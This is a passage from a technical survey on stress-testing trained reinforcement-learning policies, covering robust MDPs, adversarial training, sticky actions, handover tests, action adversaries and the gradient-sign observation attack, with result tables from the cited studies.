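| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, and that ordinary training on varied environments was enough for fairly good interpolation. However, the averages obscure large differences between tasks and between algorithms. PPO never balanced the pendulum when trained and tested under default conditions, and it scored zero for extrapolation on that task, where A2C scored 90.3%. Without the pendulum, the average extrapolation scores are 58.4% for A2C and 58.0% for PPO. EPOpt beat plain PPO on all three averages, but mostly failed to learn when combined with A2C.

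The results also varied between tasks. On the one-legged Hopper, PPO fell from 85.5% by default to 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, PPO did better at extrapolation (90.2%) than at interpolation (84.1%). Packer and colleagues traced this to extreme settings that combined a light car with a strong push, which made the hill easy to climb. Settings further from the training values are therefore not always harder.

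The default and interpolation scores also come from different policies, one trained on fixed conditions and one on varied conditions, so the difference between them does not measure how much performance a single frozen policy loses when conditions change. To measure that loss, a tester needs the default-trained policy's separate results in the random and extreme versions, which the summary merges into the extrapolation score.

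### The worst case in an uncertainty set

Packer's protocol averages over environments. A *robust MDP* replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones, and the aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\hat P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \hat P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

When the policy is frozen, we only need to find the minimum over $\mathcal{U}$. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common choice of $\mathcal{U}$, the set of all transition distributions within a fixed distance of the nominal one.

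Researchers usually assume that the transition probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, a property called rectangularity, because this makes a policy's worst-case value easier to compute. The standard method calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Under rectangularity, it can use the worst next-state distribution for each state and action without considering the others. If the distributions are linked, for instance because the same friction applies everywhere, they have to be chosen together, and no efficient general method is known.

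This convenient assumption makes the results pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to push off and then swing its leg forward on a floor of unknown friction. It loses 10 points on every real floor: on a slippery one it loses them all in the push-off, and on a sticky one it loses them all in the swing, because the foot drags. If friction can vary independently between the two phases, the set also includes a floor that is slippery during the push-off and sticky during the swing, so the worst case is a loss of 20 points. The calculated return is still a valid lower bound for every floor in the set, but it can be far below what the robot would score on any real floor. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for gusts of wind, which can change from step to step.

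A tester can avoid this problem by running the policy in a finite set of fixed environments. Chen and colleagues rescaled the mass and friction of the robot's parts by factors from 0.2 to 1.8, which gave an 11 × 11 grid of environments with the nominal one in the centre. They reported the lowest average return among the cells at each distance from the centre. Each cell is a consistent environment, so the minimum does not come from an impossible mixture. The grid can still miss a bad combination that lies between its cells or involves a third parameter.

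Chen and colleagues note that training for the worst case generally lowers average performance, but on the four-legged Ant their method reached a higher final return than ordinary PPO even in the nominal environment. Training used small worst-case shifts in the next state and never varied mass or friction, yet the method achieved higher returns than the alternatives on Ants with normal or reduced mass and normal or increased friction. On the simpler Cartpole task, the gain appeared only at the three lowest mass settings. Each result averages four training runs.

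### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a second agent learns to find conditions in which the first performs badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) bases this method on the observation that errors in a simulator's physics act like extra forces.

They trained a *protagonist* $\mu$, which performs the task, against an *adversary* $\nu$, which applies forces to its body. Both observe the state and act at the same time. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so the objective is

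$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^{\mu}_t, a^{\nu}_t)\right].$$

The protagonist learns for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed protagonist, and the cycle repeats. In Walker2D, the adversary outputs four numbers, a horizontal and a vertical force on each foot. The limit on these forces plays the same role as the size of the uncertainty set, and a limit of zero gives ordinary training.

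Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. In one test, they froze the protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies did better than the baseline, partly because they had trained against similar opponents. They also changed mass and friction with no adversary present, which is a more informative test because the protagonist had not trained on those changes. When friction changed, the baseline's returns fell significantly, and those of the adversarially trained policies fell less.

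Pinto and colleagues found that adversarial training caused little loss of performance under nominal conditions. The best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best baseline. On Hopper, the scores were 3,590 and 3,614. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses both types of test, with mass and friction sweeps during training and a new adversary trained against the frozen policy at the end.

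The adversary chooses its force anew in each state, so it can vary the transitions about as freely as an independent uncertainty set allows. An exact calculation over such a set can make a policy appear worse than it would be in any real environment, but a learned adversary may miss the most damaging forces and so make the policy appear too safe. A high score against one adversary is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a tester would do better to train several with different seeds.

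A learned adversary can also reveal how a policy fails. While the Hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary counteracted gravity and reduced friction. An engineer could follow up on the second result by testing the robot on a slippery floor.

### The Indoor-Training Effect

It is natural to assume that a policy trained in the perturbed environment would beat one trained in the nominal environment. Bono and colleagues found many cases where this was false. They rewrote small versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, listed every reachable state, and calculated the full transition function. They then added Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the probability of each possible next state:

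$$P_\delta(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{|S|\, P(s' \mid s, a) + \delta_{s'}}{|S| + \sum_{x} \delta_{x}}.$$

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one, and multiplying by the number of states $|S|$ stops the noise from outweighing the legal moves in a large game. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5 and made some previously impossible transitions possible. Other variants changed the rules more meaningfully, for example by letting ghosts teleport. There were 60 environments in total.

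For each altered game, Bono and colleagues compared agents trained in the original game with agents trained in the altered one, and tested both in the altered one. They averaged the results over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. In several PacMan, Pong and Breakout variants, the agents trained in the original game, without noise, scored higher. They called this the *Indoor-Training Effect*, by analogy with a tennis player who learns the basics indoors before playing in the wind.

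The effect reversed in one PacMan layout, where the agents trained in the original game did worse. Bono and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each agent had tried, and found that the agent trained in the original game tended to do worse when the two agents had explored different pairs. They also report that this difference in exploration correlates with the reward gap (0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong). By their definition of the gap, however, a positive correlation would mean the opposite, so the comparison of group averages is safer evidence.

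Most of these agents stored a separate value for every state-action pair instead of using a neural network, so the results may not carry over to robot policies. They still matter when testers choose a comparison, because a policy trained in the perturbed environment gives some idea of the return possible there but may fall well short of the best.

### Rearranged kitchens

The Overcooked experiments by Wang and Liu changed only the starting arrangement of a simulated kitchen, so the transition probabilities stayed the same. They are still useful here because they changed the true state and compared random changes with deliberately harmful ones. Each altered kitchen had up to three extra objects. The table gives average scores for the Cross layout.

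| Training | Usual kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| Varied partners | 399 | 76 | 19 |
| Training against small observation errors | 288 | 48 | 51 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 392 | 173 | 91 |
| Wang and Liu's defence, applied to self-play | 460 | 279 | 196 |

Random changes alone reduced the self-play policy's score by 91%, so exposing the weakness hardly required an attacker. The effect was smaller in simpler kitchens. In the Coordination Ring layout, random changes reduced the score of the policy trained with varied partners from 366 to 235.

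The policy in the last row was trained with Wang and Liu's defence, which first teaches it to keep acting sensibly in altered kitchens and then continues with reinforcement learning. It scored 279 after random changes, so the extra objects had not made the task impossible, and most of the self-play policy's loss was avoidable. Protection against small observation errors helped somewhat against chosen changes, but it lowered the score in the usual kitchen by more than a quarter.

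### Simplified Atari games

A policy may score badly in an altered environment because the new task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by making games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, edits an Atari game's memory while the game runs.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so a policy can rely on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. HackAtari holds the opponent still whenever the ball is moving towards the policy's paddle. The ball moves as before and the opponent is weaker, but the opponent's position no longer indicates where the ball is. The table shows scores before and after this and other changes for policies trained with three algorithms. All the policies had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames.

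| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

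In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. DQN scored nothing when the cars were stationary, even though this should make the game trivial. But IMPALA coped with the stopped cars, and both agents took advantage of the stationary enemies in Star Gunner.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, each of which had one change. IMPALA's score fell by more than half in 10 of them, and the other standard algorithms did worse.

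The human comparison supports the claim that most of these changes made the games easier for a beginner, but it is an imperfect standard for frozen policies. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version. The study also measured each player's change relative to their own original score, so a novice who went from 200 points to 400 would show a 100% improvement, while an expert policy that fell from 10,000 to 1,000 would show a 90% loss despite still scoring higher.

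The Pong result is the most convincing evidence of a shortcut, because the change targeted a specific cue. In Pong, the score of a PPO policy that received simplified pictures of the game's objects instead of the full image fell only from 18 to 12. Several other HackAtari changes alter colours or restrict shooting, so the benchmark also includes observation and action perturbations.

### Access, plausibility and changes to the task

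Transition tests need access to the simulator, which can take a lot of work to get. Atari's source code is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues had to find the memory cells that control each object. Bono and colleagues' method requires a list of every reachable state, which is practical only for small games. On a physical robot, a tester can add weight or change the floor, but cannot easily repeat a gust of wind exactly.

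Choosing physically plausible changes also takes judgement. Pinto and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong adversary can always prevent success. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) sets a separate force limit for each environment. The limit is lower for sensitive tasks such as Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, where stronger forces made the policy collapse completely. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), an unrestricted adversary chose forces that made it virtually impossible to earn reward on Walker2D and two similar tasks, and the protagonist failed to learn. The paper proposes penalising the adversary for choosing conditions under which no policy could reach a set return. The same problem arises when testing a frozen policy, because a tester learns nothing about the policy from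 a score of zero under impossible conditions.

The right behaviour may change even under possible conditions. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching enemies or by reaching a baby kangaroo, and trained policies mostly punch. Removing the enemies makes the route safe but also removes the policies' main source of points. Their scores of about zero show that they had not learned to go to the baby, but are weak evidence of how well they handle altered movement or physics. One change to Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player and increases the reward for robbing a bank. All five algorithms that Blüml and colleagues tested on it scored zero, and people's scores also fell slightly. Training a policy on the changed game would help to show how much of the algorithms' loss was avoidable.

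## Changing how actions are chosen: policy perturbations

A policy perturbation changes the actions that reach the environment, while the physics, rules and observations work as they did in training. The changed actions take the policy off its usual trajectory, so these tests mainly measure whether it can recover.

### Four ways to change the actions

| Operation | What produces the actions | What the test measures |
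|---|---|---|
| Mixing in random actions | $\hat\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \epsilon\, u(a)$, where $u$ is uniform | Recovery from outright mistakes |
| Altering the command | The policy, but the motors execute $a_t + \delta_t$ or repeat an earlier action | Tolerance of inaccurate or late execution |
| Handing over control | Another controller until step $n$, then the policy | Competence in states the policy would not reach by itself |
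| Adding noise to the weights | $\pi_{\theta+\xi}$ instead of $\pi_\theta$ | Sensitivity to errors in the network |

The first two operations can have the same effect. If a faulty controller replaces one command in ten with a random one, the robot behaves as if its policy chose at random 10% of the time. In most tests, though, the altered command stays close to the original, so a walker might have to correct the drift from a slightly low knee torque rather than the stumble from a random one.

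In a handover test, the tester lets a person, another policy or a random number generator act for a while, then gives the frozen policy control of an ordinary environment. Nothing interferes with the policy after that, so any loss of reward comes from the state in which it took over. Under continuing noise, by contrast, even a perfect policy would lose some reward because it would keep losing part of its control.

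Weight noise changes behaviour more consistently than action noise. Suppose a controller pushes a marker back towards zero with a force proportional to its distance from zero. If the tester changes the proportion, every push becomes too strong or too weak, but the controller still does nothing at zero. Action noise would move the marker even at zero. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar example, and adds that any action caused by weight noise is one the network can produce with some setting of its weights.

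There is also a mathematical link between the two kinds of noise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon (2025) for a policy whose return stays flat under weight changes up to size $E$. Such a policy is also robust to action changes up to a size $D$, where

$$D \le \lVert J \rVert E + O(E^2)$$

and $J$ measures how strongly the actions respond to the weights. If the actions barely respond, $D$ is small, so a policy that passes a weight-noise test may still be fragile when its motors are inaccurate.

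### Random starts and sticky actions in Atari games

Atari researchers adopted several of these operations to prevent agents from scoring well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves and ignoring the screen. Agents could do this because the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, originally started each game in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome.

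*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. The Brute records every sequence of actions it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games.

One remedy was to begin each test with a random number of idle steps, usually up to 30. But *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that this leaves only about 30 possible starting states, which an agent can still memorise. In some games, such as Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

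Human starts place the agent partway through a game that a person has played. They produce much more varied situations, but the scores are hard to compare. For example, a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that takes over late cannot earn that many. After either kind of start, the game is deterministic again, so methods like the Brute still do well.

Taking occasional random actions perturbs the policy throughout the episode and matches the ε-greedy exploration that many agents train with. However, it can be too disruptive. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send the player over the edge.

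Machado and colleagues recommended *sticky actions* instead. At each frame, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's current choice and the stickiness $\varsigma$ is normally 0.25. The formula repeats the agent's last choice, but their explanation of delays assumes that the game repeats the last action it executed. The two versions differ when several repeats occur in a row. Under the second, a new command waits a third of a frame on average, or about six milliseconds. Many agents choose an action only once every four frames, and the chance that such a choice misses all four is 0.4%.

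Sticky actions are also less disruptive than a random delay, because the agent can switch to a different action. In Q\*bert, the agent can release the joystick before landing near the edge, and the old command will probably not last long enough to push it off.

The table compares scores with and without sticky actions for the Brute, DQN (a neural-network method) and Sarsa(λ) (a simpler method that uses hand-designed visual features).

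| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Only the Brute lost most of its score. The agents in the sticky condition had also trained with sticky actions, and the scores come from the last 100 episodes of training, so these results do not test frozen policies. They show that stickiness makes memorising a sequence a poor way to learn. A DQN policy trained without sticky actions might lose more of its score when first run with them.

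Sticky actions later became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turned them on by default. In its experiments, they usually lowered scores, but Rainbow still beat DQN. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still outperformed the human baseline when it trained and played with sticky actions.

### Whether these tests detect memorisation

The Brute is an extreme case because it never uses the screen to choose an action. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) asked whether the same tests would detect a neural network that had memorised its training levels. They used simple mazes containing two objects worth +1 each and two worth −1 each. A fifth object ended the episode and was worth 0.1, so the maximum score was 2.1. An agent that failed to finish within 200 steps lost a point.

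They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones. In a second condition, they randomly reversed the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes. An agent could then succeed in training only by memorising which objects were good in which maze, and good scores on new mazes were impossible by design. These are the scores of agents with convolutional networks in the simplest mazes, which were empty 9 × 9 rooms:

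| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random signs: training | Random signs: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four training scores were perfect, so they could not be used to predict how well the agents would do in new mazes. Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. The agents that had failed in new mazes still scored highly.

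Individual episodes suggest why. One agent, trained on ten mazes with tunnels, was tested with sticky actions in a familiar maze. It stepped off its route, stepped back and finished with almost the maximum score. It had learned what Zhang and colleagues call a "soft" lookup table, which still works one or two squares from the memorised path. When they started the agent in a distant part of the same maze, it stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out, losing points by walking into walls. Another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random signs, had memorised the value of every object but had also learned to navigate properly, so it coped with random starts too.

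Random starts can therefore detect an agent that has memorised routes, but not one that has memorised rewards. Zhang and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations, but the average scores support the same conclusion about sticky actions. At a stickiness of 0.99, agents that had never trained with sticky actions lost little of their score. At that level the game almost always executes the agent's choice from the previous frame, which is usually still sensible in a maze.

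When Zhang and colleagues instead repeated the last *executed* action, every agent stood still at high stickiness. This version of the test was no more informative, since agents trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as those trained on 10,000.

A good score with sticky actions is strong evidence that a policy is not replaying a fixed sequence, but weak evidence that it will perform well on a new level. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on levels held out from training, even when the environment is noisy.

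### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way of describing how far a test takes a policy from familiar ground. They divide the valid states of a game into three sets, where $\alpha$ is a small probability:

- **On-policy states** are those that the trained policy meets with probability greater than $\alpha$ from the normal start.
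- **Off-policy states** are the other states that some policy would meet with probability greater than $\alpha$.
- **Unreachable states** are valid, but no policy would meet them from the normal start with probability greater than $\alpha$.

In their example of the third set, an agent on a small grid has to move right at every step. It can never reach the upper left corner, but if a tester puts it there, it can still get to the goal.

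The definitions of good performance apply to agents that estimate how much reward they will collect. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the agent's estimate from state $s$, $v_\pi(s)$ the return it actually gets, and $v^*(s)$ the best possible return. An agent has high *repetition* performance if

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

for every on-policy state, where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small tolerances. High *interpolation* and *extrapolation* performance mean that similar conditions hold in off-policy and unreachable states respectively, for every first action the agent might take. Packer and colleagues use the same two words for something else, namely success inside and outside a range of physical parameters.

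Witty and colleagues consider extrapolation the most informative of the three tests, because an agent that had merely memorised every reachable state could pass the other two. Testers also often don't know which off-policy states the agent visited while exploring in training.

They tested these ideas on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a grid of 88 line segments. The player earns points the first time it travels along each segment, and dies if it touches any of the five enemies. To control the game's state, they built a close copy called Intervenidar and trained an advanced version of DQN on it.

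They produced off-policy states in three ways, each time giving the agent control after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps:

- For **human starts**, four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues took states from 75 of the longer recordings.
- For **agent swaps**, a different trained agent played first. The alternatives had smaller networks or had begun their training episodes with random moves.
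- For **random actions**, the agent played normally, then made 10 or 20 random moves before regaining control.

Editing the board before play produced unreachable states. The edits removed between one and four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in between one and four segments, or changed the player's starting position.

These five edits fall outside policy perturbation because they don't change how the agent chooses actions. The agent also observes the edited board accurately. Most of the edits change the starting state, as in Wang and Liu's kitchens. Adding a segment arguably changes the transitions too, because it lets the player move where it previously could not.

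The agent did worse in both off-policy and unreachable states, and it did worst with filled segments and new starting positions. In these two tests it mostly stood still and often died without completing any segments. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left less of the board to complete.

To check that the edited games were still playable, Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each type of edit. These agents reached 77% of the original agent's normal score with filled segments and 90% with new starting positions, so most of the loss in those two tests was avoidable. The agent trained with missing enemies reached only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so its training probably failed, and the original agent's score in that test has no useful comparison.

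The agent's reward estimates were roughly accurate in normal play but always too high in off-policy and unreachable states. The overestimates were largest in the tests where the agent scored lowest.

More varied training helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions beat the original in every test, and nearly doubled its score after human starts and all five edits. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers also helped, and stopping training early helped slightly. These results come from one game, so the size of the effects may differ in others.

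The relay experiments by Lan and colleagues apply agent swaps to simulated robots, where handovers made most PPO humanoids and walkers fall. Recordings suggest that each humanoid policy keeps its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differs from policy to policy, so a policy that takes over has to move the body into its own posture without falling.

These robots' estimates were not overconfident in the way the Amidar agent's were. For humanoids trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, the estimate averaged 590 in a policy's own states. After a handover from another SAC policy, it averaged 305 when the policy went on to succeed and 103 when it failed. A low estimate is therefore a warning sign, but the estimates for successes and failures overlap too much to predict individual falls.

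### Two models of action robustness

The tests so far use random actions or those of an unrelated controller. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) considers an adversary that chooses actions to reduce the return. It defines two models, both with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In the *probabilistic* model, the adversary $\bar\pi$ takes complete control with probability $\alpha$ at each step:

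$$\pi_{P}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

In the *noisy* model, it always has partial control, and the motors execute a weighted average of the two actions:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\,\bar b, \qquad b \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s), \quad \bar b \sim \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s).$$

A policy's robust value is its expected return against the worst adversary. Suppose a policy chooses a torque of −0.8, the adversary chooses +1, and $\alpha = 0.1$. In the probabilistic model, the motor applies −0.8 nine times out of ten and +1 otherwise. In the noisy model, it applies the weighted average, −0.62, every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the noisy model to a constant force, such as extra weight.

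The best policy against a probabilistic adversary does not have to be random. Only one side acts at each step, so the policy's best action does not depend on what the adversary would have done. In the noisy model, the two actions combine, and the policy may do better by being unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors. Tessler and colleagues also prove that the probabilistic model is a special case of a robust MDP. The tester does not have to specify an uncertainty set because $\alpha$ determines it. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates this set to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An adversary of strength $\alpha$ can change the action distribution by at most $\alpha$ on that measure.

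Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against both adversaries, then tested them without an adversary on body masses not used in training. They also replaced some actions with random ones. On most tasks, both methods beat the baseline, even under nominal conditions. Training against bad actions therefore also gave some protection against changed physics. On pole balancing, however, policies trained with the probabilistic method did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for them to learn the task. The noisy method was also very sensitive to its training settings.

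### Optimal action adversaries

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much more a well-planned attack harms a policy than random noise does. Their adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the action, with no component larger than $\epsilon$ in magnitude. When the policy is frozen, finding the best adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the policy is part of the environment and the adversary's reward is $-r$.

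Nie and colleagues avoid training a separate adversary by learning a pessimistic value function:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\big]\right].$$

This is the return the policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the adversary interferes as harmfully as possible at every later step. An ordinary value function assumes no interference after the current step, so an attack based on it targets immediate damage and misses perturbations that lead to a fall several steps later.

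The table gives average returns under five conditions. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other robots, where actions range from −1 to 1. "Extreme random" means that each component is randomly set to either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. In the first column, "Noise" means training with random action noise, and "OA" is the new training method, which uses $Q_{\text{adv}}$.

| Robot and training | No attack | Random | Extreme random | Short-sighted | Far-sighted |
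|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| Walker2D, PPO with noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 4,179 | 2,621 | 899 |
| Walker2D, OA-PPO | 4,705 | 4,650 | 4,538 | 3,291 | 1,936 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| Hopper, OA-PPO | 3,413 | 3,379 | 3,244 | 2,967 | 2,575 |
| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| Ant, OA-PPO | 3,135 | 2,588 | 1,961 | 890 | 523 |

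For the ordinary PPO walker, random noise reduced the return by 1%, extreme random noise by 8% and the far-sighted attack by 69%. All three had the same size limit, so the direction and timing of the perturbations mattered much more than their size. A policy can therefore look almost unaffected in a random-noise test even though perturbations within the same limit could, in the worst case, remove most of its return. The walker trained with random noise still scored only 899 against the far-sighted attack.

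The new method had the highest return in every column, including the one with no attack. It still lost 59% of its return on Walker2D under the far-sighted attack. The true worst-case return may be even lower, because the attack relies on a learned value function and an approximate search for $\delta$.

Nie and colleagues also tested Tessler and colleagues' two methods, reporting whichever scored higher. On Hopper under the short-sighted attack, the better score was 2,381, against 1,110 for the standard algorithm TD3. But on HalfCheetah with no attack, it was 1,461, against 9,745 for TD3. These results are much less favourable than Tessler and colleagues' own, perhaps partly because the methods are sensitive to training settings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) also found that an adversary of fixed strength can interfere with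 learning and lower returns, and that adjusting its strength during training reduces this drop in returns.

### Low cost and limited reach

Most action tests are easy to run because they need no access to the simulator's internals. Agent swaps require a second trained policy, and human starts require recordings. A far-sighted attack takes more computation, because Nie and colleagues had to train a separate value function for each policy they attacked. Using their method in training raised the training time for a PPO walker from 1.6 to 3.05 hours, and for a TD3 walker from 1.87 to 5.41 hours.

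These tests also leave the task unchanged, which makes a low score easier to interpret. When a successful controller hands over to the policy, the tester knows that the robot could still have completed the task, and that the dynamics are the same as in training. This advantage is weaker when the interference continues throughout the episode.

The main limit is that changed actions can only produce outcomes that the existing actions already allow. With a perturbed policy $\hat\pi$, the probability of the next state is

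$$\Pr(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

so if no action could lead from $s$ to $s'$ before, none can now. A walker's joint torques cannot make the floor slippery or push the torso from outside. In Freeway, no joystick move stops the cars, so no action test would have revealed that DQN scores nothing when they are stationary. And in Amidar, the player cannot fill in a line segment before the game begins.

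## Changing what the agent sees: observation perturbations

An observation perturbation changes only what the policy observes. If $o_t$ is the correct observation and $\hat o_t$ the altered one, the policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat o_t)$, and the environment applies that action to the true state. Testers use these perturbations to predict how a policy will perform under poor sensors, unfamiliar lighting or deliberate tampering.

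### Five forms

| Form | What the policy receives | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | $o_t + \xi_t$, with a new random $\xi_t$ at each step | Electrical interference |
| Constant offset | $o_t + b$, with the same $b$ throughout | A badly calibrated joint sensor |
| Missing input | Part of $o_t$ replaced by zeros or a black image | A disconnected camera |
| Natural visual change | A blurred, brighter or shifted image | A dirty lens or a knocked camera |
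| Computed change | $o_t + \eta_t$, with a small $\eta_t$ chosen to mislead the network | Tampering |

Like a constant force, a constant offset can cause a lasting error where noise of the same size does not. In the example of the marker on a line, the policy chooses $a = -x$ to bring the marker back to zero. If every reading is 0.1 too high, the marker moves to −0.1 and stays there, because the reading there is zero. With random errors of typical size 0.1, the marker moves around but its average position is zero, so a test that adds only random noise would miss the problem. Memory doesn't help with the offset in this example, because the false readings change from step to step exactly as correct ones would.

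### The gradient-sign method

Computed changes came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where researchers had found that tiny alterations to a picture could change a network's answer. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, started the work on trained policies. They used the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per image:

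1. The network receives the image $x$ and assigns a probability to each action.
2. The attacker treats the most probable action as the correct one, and defines a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ that rises as that action's probability falls. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for its output.
3. The attacker calculates the gradient of $J$ with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the loss.
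4. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in its own direction:

$$\hat x = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the gradient of its policy is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted its value estimates into probabilities to calculate a usable gradient.

Such small changes work because the input has so many pixels. The policies received four 84 × 84 greyscale images at a time, or 28,224 numbers. If the network's output were a weighted sum with weights of equal size $w$, the gradient-sign change would shift it by $28{,}224\,\epsilon w$. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, shifting it by about $168\,\epsilon w$. Real networks are often close to linear for small changes to the input.

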